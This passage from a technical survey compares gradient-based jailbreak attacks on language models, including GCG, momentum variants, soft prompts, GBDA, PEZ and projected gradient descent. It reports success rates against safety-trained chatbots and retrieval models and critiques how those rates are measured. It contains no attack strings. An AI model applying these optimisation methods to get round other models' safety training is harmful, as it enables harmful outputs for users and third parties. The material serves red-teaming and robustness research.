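| Tan and colleagues | 200 | 100 | 20,000 |
| Zhang and Wei | 20 | 256 | 5,120 |

All four works call the method GCG, but the largest of these budgets is almost a hundred times the smallest. A low success rate after 5,000 evaluations is weak evidence that the rate would still be low after 256,000.

### The 2023 results

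Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt and with PEZ and GBDA, two methods that adjust continuous numbers instead of tokens. Each method could change 20 tokens and ran for 500 steps. The hardest test was to make a model output an exact string, on average 16 tokens long, that its safety training should have prevented. Exact matching avoids the problems of keyword lists and model judges. A second test counted any reasonable attempt to comply with a request as a success. In a third, each method used 25 requests to find a single string, which Zou and colleagues then tested on 100 new requests.

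| Method | Exact string, Vicuna 7B | Exact string, Llama 2 7B | Single request, Vicuna 7B | Single request, Llama 2 7B | New requests, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 99% | 56% | 84% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 95% | 45% | 35% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 1% |
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

GCG's lead over AutoPrompt depends heavily on the test. The two methods perform nearly the same on single requests to Vicuna, and both scored 98% on new requests to Vicuna. Vicuna is so easy to attack that these tests can't separate the methods. GCG does better when the model must produce an exact string, with every token correct, and when one attack string must work on many requests to Llama 2.

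Since the two methods used the same number of candidates per step, Zou and colleagues credit the difference to searching all positions, though they called the size of the effect surprising. Part of the effect may come from AutoPrompt testing the same swaps more than once. Both methods used lists of 256 tokens per position and batches of 512 candidates. GCG can fill its batch from 5,120 listed swaps, but AutoPrompt searches a single position, which offers only 256. If Zou and colleagues drew AutoPrompt's candidates from its list the same way they drew GCG's, at least half of AutoPrompt's forward passes in each step repeated a swap it had already tested.

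The fifth-best token at each of thirty positions is probably a better candidate than the 150th-best token at one of them, as Su and colleagues argue. They also describe how a search that tests only one position per step can get stuck. If no token on the list for that position lowers the loss, the string stays the same, and the search may pick the same position again and repeat the same tests. With only two positions, it does so half the time. Once every position has failed, the search can only repeat earlier tests.

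Su and colleagues tested the idea by comparing two attacks with 150 candidates per step. One took them all at a single random position, and the other took five at each of 30 positions. Against a retrieval model called ANCE, searching all positions raised the success rate by about 15 percentage points on one collection of questions and 17 on another. Their attack also moves on to lower-ranked tokens when the first batch fails, so the gain isn't due to the spread of positions alone. The result is still consistent with what Zou and colleagues found on a different kind of model and with a different loss.

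### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The models in the 2023 comparison were early open chatbots. Tan and colleagues ran GCG on three newer ones, with ten random seeds for each request. The requests came from AdvBench, the benchmark Zou and colleagues released with GCG, and from a second set that asked for code. Tan and colleagues judged the replies by keyword matching for refusal phrases, which they call prefix-based judging, and separately by having GPT-4o assess the content. In practice, the keyword matching mostly tests how a reply opens.

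| Model | AdvBench, refusal phrases | AdvBench, GPT-4o | Coding requests, refusal phrases | Coding requests, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 68.7% | 39.9% | 80.6% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | – | 4.0% | – | 12.3% |

On AdvBench, the refusal-phrase check overstates the attack success rate by about 30 percentage points for both of the smaller models. GCG makes this error more likely because it optimises only the opening words of the reply. The check didn't work for GPT-OSS 20B because that model writes out its reasoning, which rarely contains the listed phrases even when the model declines. Tan and colleagues therefore used only GPT-4o to judge its replies.

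As judged by GPT-4o, the success rate on AdvBench falls from 62.6% to 4.0% as the models grow from half a billion to 20 billion weights. Tan and colleagues suggest that larger models have more complicated loss surfaces, which trap a greedy search more easily. They didn't test this explanation, and three models are too few to establish a trend. The models also come from three different developers, with different safety training, and only the largest is described as writing out its reasoning. The search used only 8% of the usual number of evaluations, which could lower the success rate most where good strings are hardest to find.

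Models of about the same size can differ just as much. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG on five models with roughly 7 billion weights each, using 100 AdvBench requests and GPT-4 as the judge. They optimised the free tokens once after the request, as is usual, and once before it.

| Model | Tokens after the request | Tokens before the request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 11% | 10% |
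| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45% | 60% |
| Vicuna 7B | 91% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 94% | 71% |

With the tokens in their usual place, the attack's success rate ranges from 11% to 94%, a wider range than Tan and colleagues found across models with half a billion to 20 billion weights. Model size can't explain that spread. The two Qwen2.5 models are a fairer comparison because they belong to one family, and the larger one does look harder to attack, with a success rate of 45% against 62.6%. But the two studies used different judges, so even this is weak evidence.

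The better position depends on the model. Moving the tokens to the front helped on Qwen2.5 but hurt on Mistral. Eddoubi and colleagues also tried each finished string in both places, counting a success if either worked. For strings optimised in front of the request, this raised the success rate on Vicuna from 83% to 99%. Some of that gain comes from having two tries, but the result shows that a tester who tries the string in only one place can miss weaknesses.

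### Averaging the gradient over steps

GCG throws its gradient away after every step. Zhang and Wei keep some of it, using momentum, a standard technique from training neural networks. Their variant, Momentum Accelerated GCG (MAC), ranks tokens by a running average m:

$$m \leftarrow \mu m + (1 - \mu) g_t$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient at the current step and μ is a number between 0 and 1. With μ = 0 the method is GCG. With μ = 0.6, the newest gradient has a weight of 0.4, the one before it 0.24, and the one before that 0.144. Everything after the shortlist stays the same, including the exact loss tests. The idea is that a gradient is accurate only for the string at which the attacker computed it, and each swap changes the string. A token that scores well over several steps is less likely to owe its place on the list to one unusual gradient.

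On single requests this made almost no difference. After 20 steps against Vicuna 7B, GCG succeeded on 75.0% of requests and MAC on 72.4% to 76.6%, depending on μ. The standard deviations over five runs were between 1 and 5 points, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

The gain was larger when one string had to work on many requests. In that setting, the average success rate on Vicuna rose from 38.1% to 48.6% with μ = 0.6, but fell to 35.9% with μ = 0.2. The standard deviation across runs was 8.7 points for GCG and 15.0 for MAC. With five runs of each, treated as independent, the 10.5-point difference is about 1.4 standard errors, which is suggestive at best. The gain on Mistral 7B was 3 points. Zhang and Wei judged success by refusal keywords, a method they acknowledge is controversial.

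Their baseline may also have made momentum look better than it is. In their algorithm for many requests, each step uses the gradient from one request, and only the running average carries over information from the others. Setting μ = 0 removes that information. The version by Zou and colleagues adds up the gradients from all the current requests at every step, so it already uses the information that momentum restores. When Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 search methods on single requests with equal compute, MAC's average rank was about 3.5 and GCG's about 4.5, a gap smaller than the 1.48 needed for statistical significance.

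Tan and colleagues tried a different change, T-GCG, which adds randomness at two points. Tokens enter the lists with probabilities that depend on their gradient scores, and the search sometimes moves to a candidate whose loss is slightly above the lowest, which may help it escape a point where every nearby swap looks worse. On Llama 3.2 1B, the success rate measured by refusal phrases rose from 68.7% to 73.6%, but the rate measured by GPT-4o's verdicts stayed the same within the margin of error.

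## Replacing tokens with continuous variables

GCG has to test its swaps because a gradient is accurate only for small changes, while the embeddings of two tokens are usually far apart. An attacker can avoid these long jumps by adjusting real numbers in small steps instead of choosing tokens, which is called a continuous relaxation. If the attack has to be text, the attacker must eventually turn the numbers back into tokens, which usually weakens the attack. Researchers call this loss of strength the discretisation gap.

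### Free embeddings

The simplest relaxation drops tokens altogether. The attacker places some adjustable vectors after the embeddings of the request, runs a forward and a backward pass, and moves all the vectors at once. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, use the update

$$e \leftarrow e - \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_e L)$$

where e holds the adjustable vectors, α is the step size, and sign turns each number in the gradient into +1 or −1. Every number therefore moves by α at each step, however steep the loss is. They tried four other versions of gradient descent and found this one the most stable.

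The earlier loss $L(x, y) = (x - 1)^2 + 2(y - 0.5)^2$ has a gradient of (−2, −2) at the starting token (0, 0). A step of α = 0.1 in each coordinate leads to (0.1, 0.1). The predicted fall in the loss is 0.4, and the actual fall is 0.37, from 1.5 to 1.13. More small steps bring the vector close to (1, 0.5), where the loss is zero, whether or not the vocabulary has a token there.

Vectors found this way are called soft prompts, as opposed to hard prompts, which are made of real tokens. A soft prompt can hold far more information. Choosing one of 32,000 tokens takes about 15 bits, so a string of 20 tokens holds about 300 bits, while 20 free vectors of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits per number, hold about 1.3 million bits. Language models can use a surprising amount of this capacity. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) showed that a model could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens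 of text almost perfectly from a single trained input vector, and packed 7,168 tokens into 16 vectors for Llama 3.2 1B. A follow-up, *Progressive Cramming* (2026), reports that models lose capability when they work from such vectors, so a vector that encodes a text isn't a full substitute for it.

Schwinn and colleagues used soft prompts to make open models answer requests they were trained to refuse. In one case, the success rate was 68.5% when they judged only the reply from the first optimisation step at which the target text appeared, and 100% when a success at any step counted. They also tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. Soft prompts recovered significantly more of the "forgotten" answers than plain questions did, so they are useful for checking whether a model has really lost the knowledge.

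### GBDA: random mixtures of tokens

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the choice of token instead of the embedding. Its method, GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack), stores an adjustable score $\theta_j$ for every vocabulary token j at every position.

1. Add a fresh random number $g_j$ to each score, then turn the scores into weights that add up to one:

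$$\tilde{p}_j = \frac{e^{(\theta_j + g_j)/T}}{\sum_{v=1}^{V} e^{(\theta_v + g_v)/T}}$$

2. Feed the model the weighted average of all the token embeddings, $\sum_j \tilde{p}_j E_j$, and compute the loss.
3. Run a backward pass to the scores and update them: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L$.

Because the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, the probability that token j gets the largest weight is exactly its softmax probability under θ. This sampling method is called Gumbel-softmax. The temperature T controls how evenly it spreads the weight. At a low temperature, nearly all of the weight goes to one token, so the mixture is close to a one-hot vector.

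After the last step, the attacker samples real tokens from the final probabilities and runs the model on the resulting text. Guo and colleagues warn that some of these texts fail even when the relaxed loss is low, so they try several samples and stop at the first that works.

The backward pass to θ starts from the same token scores that GCG uses. If $s_j = E_j \cdot g$ is the score of token j, with g now the gradient at the mixed embedding, the chain rule gives

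$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j} = \frac{\tilde{p}_j}{T}\left(s_j - \sum_{v} \tilde{p}_v s_v\right)$$

GBDA therefore raises the tokens that score better than the current average and lowers the others. But the factor $\tilde{p}_j$ means that a token with almost no weight hardly moves, however good its score is. With two tokens whose θ values differ by 2, and ignoring the noise, the weaker token has a weight of 0.12 at T = 1 but only about two billionths at T = 0.1, where the gradient is about five million times smaller. *Neuro-Symbolic Generative Diffusion Models for Physically Grounded, Robust, and Safe Generation* (2025) describes this trade-off for Gumbel-softmax in general, with low temperatures being closer to a real choice and high ones being easier for gradient methods.

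GBDA was designed to attack classifiers, and it cut the accuracy of a BERT news classifier from 95.1% to 2.5%, using extra loss terms to keep the altered stories fluent and close in meaning to the originals. It did far worse when Zou and colleagues tried it on chat models. This may be partly because a chat model has to produce a whole series of target tokens in order, while a classifier only has to give one wrong label.

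### PEZ: gradients at the nearest tokens

A mixture is an input the model never saw in training. PEZ, which Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, developed to write prompts automatically, only ever runs the model on real tokens. It keeps a continuous copy e of the prompt and repeats two operations:

$$e' = \operatorname{Proj}(e), \qquad e \leftarrow e - \gamma \nabla_{e'} L(e')$$

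Proj replaces each vector with the nearest token embedding, and γ is the step size. PEZ computes the gradient at the real tokens e′ but applies it to the continuous copy. At the end, it projects once more and returns the resulting tokens.

PEZ keeps the continuous copy so that small steps can add up. Suppose an embedding is a single number, the vocabulary has tokens at 0 and 1, and the loss is $(x - 0.4)^2$. The gradient at token 0 is −0.8, so a step of size 0.1 leads to 0.08. An attacker who projected after every step and continued from the projected point would return to 0 each time. Wen and colleagues describe this kind of stagnation in earlier methods. PEZ instead continues from 0.08, still using the gradient at token 0, and after seven steps the copy reaches 0.56, which is nearer to token 1.

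But the gradient at token 1 is +1.2, which moves the copy back to 0.44 and the prompt back to token 0. The search then alternates between the two tokens indefinitely, even though token 0 has the lower loss (0.16, against 0.36 for token 1). PEZ as written returns whichever token is nearest when it stops. Keeping the best prompt found so far is safer, as *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) does when it runs PEZ for 3,000 steps to find a text description that matches a picture.

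### Projected gradient descent on token weights

*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) also uses mixtures, but adjusts the weights directly, without a softmax or random noise. The weights at each position must be non-negative and add up to one. The set of such weights is called the probability simplex. For a vocabulary of three tokens, it is a triangle whose corners are the one-hot vectors.

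An ordinary gradient step usually leaves the simplex, so projected gradient descent (PGD) moves back to the nearest point on it:

$$p \leftarrow \Pi(p - \alpha \nabla_p L), \qquad \Pi(s)_i = \max(s_i - \psi, 0)$$

where ψ is whatever number makes the result add up to one. For example, let the weights be (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the gradient (−2, 0, 2) and the step size 0.2. The gradient step gives (0.9, 0.3, −0.2). Subtracting ψ = 0.1 and replacing negative numbers with zero gives (0.8, 0.2, 0). The third token has dropped out completely, which can't happen under softmax.

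A second projection pushes the mixture towards a single token by lowering its Gini index, $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$, which is 0 for a one-hot vector and 0.5 for an even mixture of two tokens. For example, the weights (0.8, 0.2, 0) have an index of 0.32. If the attacker sets a target of 0.18, the projection moves them to (0.9, 0.1, 0). In one run on Falcon 7B Instruct, the two projections reduced the number of tokens with nonzero weight at each position from about 65,000 to about 10.

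At every step, PGD also picks the token with the largest weight at each position, runs a forward pass on the resulting string, and records the string if it is the best so far. Geisler and colleagues also lengthen or shorten the string smoothly by letting the model's attention layers partly ignore a position.

*Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (2025) uses exponentiated gradient descent instead. The attacker multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta g_i}$, where $g_i$ is its gradient and η the step size, and rescales the results to add up to one. This keeps the weights on the simplex without a projection. In the example above, with η = 0.2, the weights would become about (0.63, 0.25, 0.11).

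### What a wrong gradient does

| Method | What the attacker adjusts | Where the backward pass runs | When real tokens appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | Embeddings | At the current vectors | Never, unless the attacker rounds them |
| GBDA | A score for every token | At a random mixture | At the end, by sampling |
| PEZ | Embeddings | At the nearest real tokens | At every step |
| PGD | A weight for every token | At the current mixture | At every step, for the record |

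GCG can make up for a poor gradient with its exact loss tests. None of these relaxations has such a stage. The gradient sets every update, at all positions together, so an error in it goes straight into the next input. (Ciosek and colleagues try to attack embeddings with predicted gradients all the same.)

PGD's single forward pass on real tokens is a much weaker check. PGD uses the result to choose which string to remember and to restart from that string after a long run without progress, but never to compare alternative moves. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* makes more use of the real tokens in its version of PGD, by sampling the model's replies to them and building the loss from those replies, but the gradient still determines where the search goes.

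GBDA and PGD optimize mixtures of tokens, so they can take steps small enough for the gradient to predict the change in loss accurately. Most of the error arises when they convert the mixtures into tokens. PEZ has some of this error at every step, because it computes the gradient at the nearest token embeddings and applies it to a separate continuous copy of the prompt.

### The discretisation gap

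The two-number loss shows how large the gap can be. Let the vocabulary contain only three tokens.

| Token | Embedding | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 1.5 |
| A | (3, 1) | 4.5 |
| C | (1, 0) | 0.5 |

If A has weight w and the starting token has the rest, the mixed embedding is (3w, w) and the loss is $11w^2 - 8w + 1.5$. The loss is lowest, at about 0.05, when w = 4/11, or about 36%. This mixture of the two worst tokens has a much lower loss than any single token. It is also the best mixture of all three, so a perfect search over mixtures would give no weight to C, the best real token. Choosing the token with the largest weight would then return the starting token, with a loss of 1.5. In this case, projecting to the nearest embedding would do better, because it would return C.

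One remedy is to penalise mixtures by adding λ times the Gini index to the loss and raising λ during the search. When λ reaches 4, the penalised loss along the line between the two tokens is $3w^2 + 1.5$, which is lowest at w = 0. The mixture has then become a single token, so the gap has closed. But this is the token the search started from, so the attack has gained nothing. Raising λ more slowly doesn't help here, because C never receives any weight during the search. An entropy penalty like this one ensures that the search ends near real tokens, but those tokens may not make a good attack.

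Temperature annealing works on the same principle. The attacker starts with a high temperature, so that many tokens share the weight and receive useful gradients, then lowers it until each position is nearly one-hot. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) describes two schedules for a Gumbel-softmax attack. One lowers the temperature steadily from 2.0 to 0.1. The other lowers it from 2.5 to 1.0 in the first half of the run, to 0.5 by the three-quarter mark, and then quickly to 0.01.

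Geisler and colleagues point out that a low temperature in GBDA makes each random sample nearly one-hot but doesn't force the underlying probabilities to concentrate on one token. If θ gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, a low-temperature sample is almost entirely one token or the other, and which one varies from draw to draw.

Cakar and colleagues also change the loss to require each target token's logit to exceed every other token's by at least 5. With this margin, the model can still prefer the target token after rounding changes the logits somewhat. They suggest that an attacker can start GCG from the rounded string, so that its exact tests could fix errors caused by rounding.

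### Why the nearest token often fails

In *Prompt Waywardness* (2021), Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues trained soft prompts for five harmless text-classification tasks on GPT-2 Large, with a penalty that kept each prompt close to the embeddings of some unrelated text, such as instructions for a different task or a random sentence. On film reviews, accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 91.9%, while the nearest tokens matched the unrelated text almost perfectly. Results on the other tasks were similar, with average losses of at most 2.3%. A soft prompt trained for one task can therefore be very close to the embeddings of text that describes another, so the nearest text may not indicate what the prompt does. The effect was stronger in larger models.

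At least one attempt to make the vectors survive rounding had little success. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, trained a single embedding that kept a reasoning model from finishing its answer. Projecting it to the nearest token returned the loss to roughly its level before training. They then added random noise during training to find an embedding that tolerated errors. Training still converged with noise ten times the typical spread of the model's embedding values, but projection undid the result as before. Projecting every 300 steps didn't help either, since the loss jumped each time and the jumps didn't shrink.

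Zhang and colleagues conclude that the nearest token is farther away than the embedding can tolerate. The direction of the move probably matters too. Random noise in thousands of dimensions has only a small component along any one direction, whereas moving to a token can remove exactly the displacement that training produced.

The gap is smaller on more forgiving tasks. Wen and colleagues compared PEZ with soft prompts on GPT-2 Large.

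| Task | No learned prompt | PEZ | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 80.8% | 88.1% | 93.4% |
| News topics, four examples per topic | 58.3% | 74.2% | 79.9% |

The hard prompts keep 58% of the soft prompt's improvement on film reviews and 73% on news. A classifier only has to score the correct label word above a few others, so a prompt can lose much of its effect and still produce the right answer.

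### An answer in German

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) compares soft and discrete suffixes on the harmless task of making a model answer English questions in German. Akar first calculated a steering vector, the average difference between the model's intermediate values on German and on English text. Adding this vector to the intermediate values pushes the model towards German. The soft and discrete searches used the same loss, the squared distance between the values a suffix produced and those the steering vector would have produced.

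Both suffixes had 20 positions. The soft one took 150 gradient steps, and the discrete one took 250 steps of GCG with 512 candidates per step, or 128,000 candidate evaluations. A language-detection program scored the replies to 30 questions, and repetitive text counted as a failure. The strength is the multiple of the steering vector that the suffix had to imitate.

| Model and suffix | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
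|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, soft | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, discrete | 53.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, soft | 93.3% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, discrete | 80.0% | 96.7% |

On Gemma at strength 1, the soft suffix worked on 29 of the 30 questions and the discrete suffix on 16. On Qwen the difference was only four questions. Most runs used a single random seed, and changing the numerical precision alone moved Gemma's discrete result from 53% to 70%, so only the large difference on Gemma is convincing.

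At strength 2 the order reversed on Qwen, where the soft suffix often produced empty replies. Akar suspects the steering vector was too strong at this setting and pushed the model's intermediate values to extremes. A soft suffix can match its target more closely than tokens can, which is a disadvantage when the target is bad.

Akar also replaced each vector of the soft suffix with its nearest token. The resulting text produced no German replies. A text suffix that works surely exists, such as "Please answer in German", but rounding the soft suffix to the nearest tokens didn't produce one.

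### Relaxations against GCG

Geisler and colleagues claim that PGD achieves the same results as GCG up to ten times faster. They tested both attacks on Vicuna 7B with 100 requests and checked the replies for refusal phrases.

| Method | Success after 60 seconds | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87% | 28.2 |
| GCG | 83% | 0.3 |
| GBDA | 40% | 29.3 |

In a minute, PGD takes about 1,700 steps and GCG about 18. A full GCG run of 500 steps would take nearly half an hour, so the comparison covers only a small fraction of a usual GCG run. PGD's times are also averages over 25 requests that ran in parallel on one graphics processor. This helps someone testing many requests, but someone with a single request wouldn't get the full benefit. Before the comparison, Geisler and colleagues tried 128 settings for PGD on 50 of the requests. They tested Vicuna and two Falcon models, but not Llama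 2, which is harder to attack.

Tuning may matter as much as the method. GBDA reached 40% in this test, after a search over 256 settings, but 4% in the test by Zou and colleagues. The details of PGD seem to matter less. Its average loss was 0.092 without the entropy projection and flexible length, and 0.078 with both, a difference smaller than the standard error. Geisler and colleagues attribute most of the improvement over GBDA to adjusting the weights directly.

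Cakar and colleagues report that their annealed Gumbel-softmax attack is 33 times faster than GCG and succeeds more often. Because they were evaluating their own method, Ben-Tov and Sharif's equal-compute ranking of 14 search methods is a more neutral test of relaxations.

Relaxations can also fail badly. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) searched for tokens that raise the scores of process reward models, which grade the steps of a maths solution. The search used weights on the simplex, with a penalty that favoured one-hot vectors. With 100 added tokens, one model's average score rose from 0.237 to 0.954. On a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, the score fell from 0.658 to 0.437. The search clearly failed there, since adding no tokens would have given a higher score. *Reward Under Attack* attributes this to the model's resistance, but a poor optimiser could also explain it.

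### Who can use an embedding attack

To use a soft prompt, an attacker must run the model, or at least control the vectors that enter its first layer. A user who can only send text can't do this, even with access to the model's scores, because text can only select whole tokens.

Schwinn and colleagues therefore direct their attack at models with published weights. Anyone who downloads such a model could also fine-tune it to remove its safety training, but they found that soft prompts took less computation than fine-tuning and were at least as successful. A soft prompt that works is evidence of a direct risk if the developer is about to publish the weights. If the developer will only ever accept text, it shows that the model can still produce the behaviour, but not whether any text would trigger it.

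GBDA, PEZ and PGD end with ordinary tokens, so anyone can type in the finished string, but finding that string requires the model's weights. These hard prompts are also easier to move to another system than soft prompts. Wen and colleagues optimised descriptions of pictures on CLIP, a model that matches text to images, and gave them to the image generator Stable Diffusion, which uses the same text encoder. On one collection of pictures, the images from PEZ's eight-token prompts had an average similarity of 0.697 to the originals, compared with 0.408 for images from soft prompts.

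## How much the gradient contributes to token search

GCG uses the gradient to shortlist candidate tokens, then computes the exact loss to choose among them. Both steps affect its success rate, so we can't tell from that rate alone how much the gradient contributes. One way to find out is to keep the exact loss tests, replace the gradient with something worse, and measure how much worse the attack performs. Ben-Tov and Sharif replaced the gradient with random numbers as part of a large comparison of search methods, and Ciosek and colleagues replaced it with a prediction that takes little compute.

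### Fourteen methods with equal compute

Ben-Tov and Sharif ran 14 search methods on four open chat models: Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 26B. Each method searched for a 20-token string that would minimise the loss on a target reply when placed after a request. With 15 requests and three random seeds, each method had 45 runs per model, or 180 in all.

Each run could use up to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> floating-point operations (individual additions and multiplications), which is roughly what one full GCG run on these models uses. For every combination of model, request and seed, the methods were ranked from 1 to 14 by the lowest loss each one reached. Each method's ranks were then averaged.

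| Method | What picks the candidate tokens | Candidates tested per step | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Gradient | 128 | About 3 |
| MAC | Running average of gradients | 256 | About 3.5 |
| GCG | Gradient | 512 | About 4.5 |
| RAL | Random numbers | 32 | About 5 |
| HotFlip | Gradient | None | Last of the 14 |

The ranks are approximate because Ben-Tov and Sharif plot most of them without printing exact values. They print mean ranks for PAL (3.49) and MAC (4.03) after adding a fifteenth method, McPAL, which combines PAL's settings with MAC's momentum. Adding a method raises each existing method's mean rank by the share of runs in which the new method beats it. McPAL's mean rank is 3.26, so it probably beats each of the two about half the time. That would put PAL near 3.0 and MAC near 3.5 in the original ranking.

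To decide which gaps could be due to chance, they used the Nemenyi test. It gives a critical difference, the smallest gap between two mean ranks that counts as significant:

$$\text{CD} = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

Here k is the number of methods, N is the number of runs per method, and q is a constant that depends on k and the significance level. For 14 methods and 180 runs per method at the usual 5% level, q is about 3.35 and the critical difference is 1.48.

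This threshold accounts for comparing all 91 pairs of methods. Comparing a single pair chosen in advance would require a gap of about 0.86. But the formula treats the 180 runs as independent, although they share the same 15 requests, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the formula gives.

### Random numbers in place of the gradient

*PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a variant of GCG, also called PAL, that takes its gradients from a second model when the attacker can't access the target's weights. Ben-Tov and Sharif had access to the weights of all their targets, so they gave PAL the target's own gradient. The *PAL* paper also introduced RAL, which replaces the gradient with random numbers, so its shortlists contain arbitrary tokens and all its progress comes from testing them.

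RAL, which never runs a backward pass, has a mean rank only about 0.5 behind that of GCG, the standard gradient attack. This gap is well within the critical difference, so by this measure RAL does as well as GCG. But RAL is about two ranks behind PAL, which is more than the critical difference, so the gradient does seem to help.

PAL and RAL also differ in how many candidates they test at each step, so the gap between them may not be due to the gradient alone. If we ignore the backward passes, which add only a few per cent, 500 steps of GCG take about as much compute as 1,000 steps of MAC, 2,000 of PAL or 8,000 of RAL. With the same compute, RAL takes four times as many steps as PAL but chooses from a quarter as many candidates at each one. A cleaner test would run both methods with 32 candidates per step and then both with 128.

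GCG may also trail partly because it tests more candidates per step. Among the three leading gradient methods, the mean rank improves as candidates per step fall from 512 to 128. GCG keeps only one swap from each batch, so if a batch of 512 contains 20 helpful swaps, it discards 19 of them. PAL could make four swaps for the same compute, though each would be the best of a smaller batch. RAL's tie with GCG may therefore reflect GCG's default settings as much as the value of the gradient. Ben-Tov and Sharif also take PAL's lead as a sign that these methods are sensitive to tuning.

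In the original comparison by Sitawarin and colleagues, PAL succeeded on 48% of requests to Llama 2 7B and RAL on 26%, with RAL limited to 25,000 queries. The gap reflects more than the gradient, because PAL also used its second model to screen 128 candidates and sent only the best 32 to the target, while RAL did no screening.

### The gradient without the tests

HotFlip is the opposite of RAL, since it relies on the gradient's estimates without testing them. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison, it did significantly worse than every other method, including RAL. It also ranked last with smaller budgets of 10<sup>17</sup>, 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>16</sup> operations.

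GBDA and PEZ, the two continuous relaxations in the comparison, also let the gradient decide every update, and both finished well below the leaders. Two methods that build a string one token at a time also finished well below the leaders, though they stopped after using less than a tenth of the compute. These results suggest that exact tests matter more than the gradient. RAL came close to GCG using random candidates and exact tests, while HotFlip, which used exact gradients but no tests, came last.

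The ranks don't show how much the losses differed. A method that reached 0.60 whenever its rival reached 0.61 would win every run. Ranks for individual requests are also noisy. When Ben-Tov and Sharif ran two implementations of GCG on Gemma 3 12B with the same settings and starting strings, one reached a lower loss than the other in 25 of 45 runs, about what chance would give. Averaging over 180 runs reduces this noise. The order of the methods also stayed largely the same when Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked them by how harmful a judge model rated the replies, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order.

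### Other tasks

The gradient may matter more for some kinds of model. Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the comparison on four embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a search engine can match passages to questions. Each method searched for 30 tokens that would make a passage rank highly for a chosen set of questions. PAL, MAC and GCG performed best, with mean ranks of 2.31, 2.48 and 3.14, ahead of RAL. With 96 runs per method, the critical difference was 2.03, so the differences among these three were not statistically significant.

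This fits with Su and colleagues' finding that the gradient ranks swaps far better than chance in retrieval models. Neither result shows why, but the objective may be simpler. An embedding attack has to move one list of numbers in one direction, while a chat attack has to make a series of target tokens likely.

Results are more mixed when the goal is to find text that describes a picture. In *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, GCG and a random search without gradients both improved quickly and finished close together, so the gradient made little difference to the choice of swaps. PEZ, which uses gradients to adjust continuous numbers, started more slowly but overtook both within 100 steps. How much the gradient helps therefore depends on how a method uses it as well as on the task.

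### Predicting the gradient

Random numbers are the worst possible substitute for a gradient. Ciosek and colleagues tested a better one by training a linear formula to predict the gradient from h, the intermediate values at the model's 18th layer:

$$\hat{g} = A h + b$$

The matrix A and the list b are fixed after training. During an attack, the formula needs only a forward pass up to that layer and one multiplication. GCG then builds its shortlists from $\hat{g}$ instead of the true gradient g and tests the candidates as before.

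To train the predictor for HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, they ran GCG for 25 steps on each of 80 requests and recorded the starting string and the string after each step. This gave 26 strings per request, or 2,080 in all. They then added seven copies of each string, each with one random token changed, for a total of 16,640 examples. For the test, they attacked 320 new requests for 25 steps each, with 64 candidate tokens for each position, and did the same with 100 requests from JailbreakBench.

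| Model and benchmark | GCG with exact gradients | GCG with predicted gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, JailbreakBench | 60.0% | 69.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, HarmBench | 17.2% | 19.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, JailbreakBench | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, HarmBench | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3 4B, JailbreakBench | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The success rates are nearly the same in five of the six rows. In the sixth, on Qwen2.5, predicted gradients did nine points better, but this could easily be chance because each figure is based on only 100 requests and is uncertain by nine or ten points either way. The two Qwen3 rows are of little use for this comparison because the attack hardly ever worked on that model, even with exact gradients.

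Ciosek and colleagues also tried random strings with no search, which succeeded on 5.9% of the HarmBench requests to Qwen2.5. This shows that the search matters, but not whether the prediction does. As they point out, the baseline has no loss tests, so it isn't equivalent to GCG with random candidates. Without that comparison, the near-tie could mean either that the predicted gradient is good enough to find useful tokens or that GCG works with almost any shortlist. RAL's results suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right.

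### Attacks that follow the gradient directly

Predicted gradients did much worse when Ciosek and colleagues used them to change embeddings. These attacks keep the request's tokens but shift the numbers in their embeddings, within a fixed limit. Each step moves every number up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The team tested one, two, five and ten steps on the HarmBench requests that Qwen2.5 3B refused without an attack.

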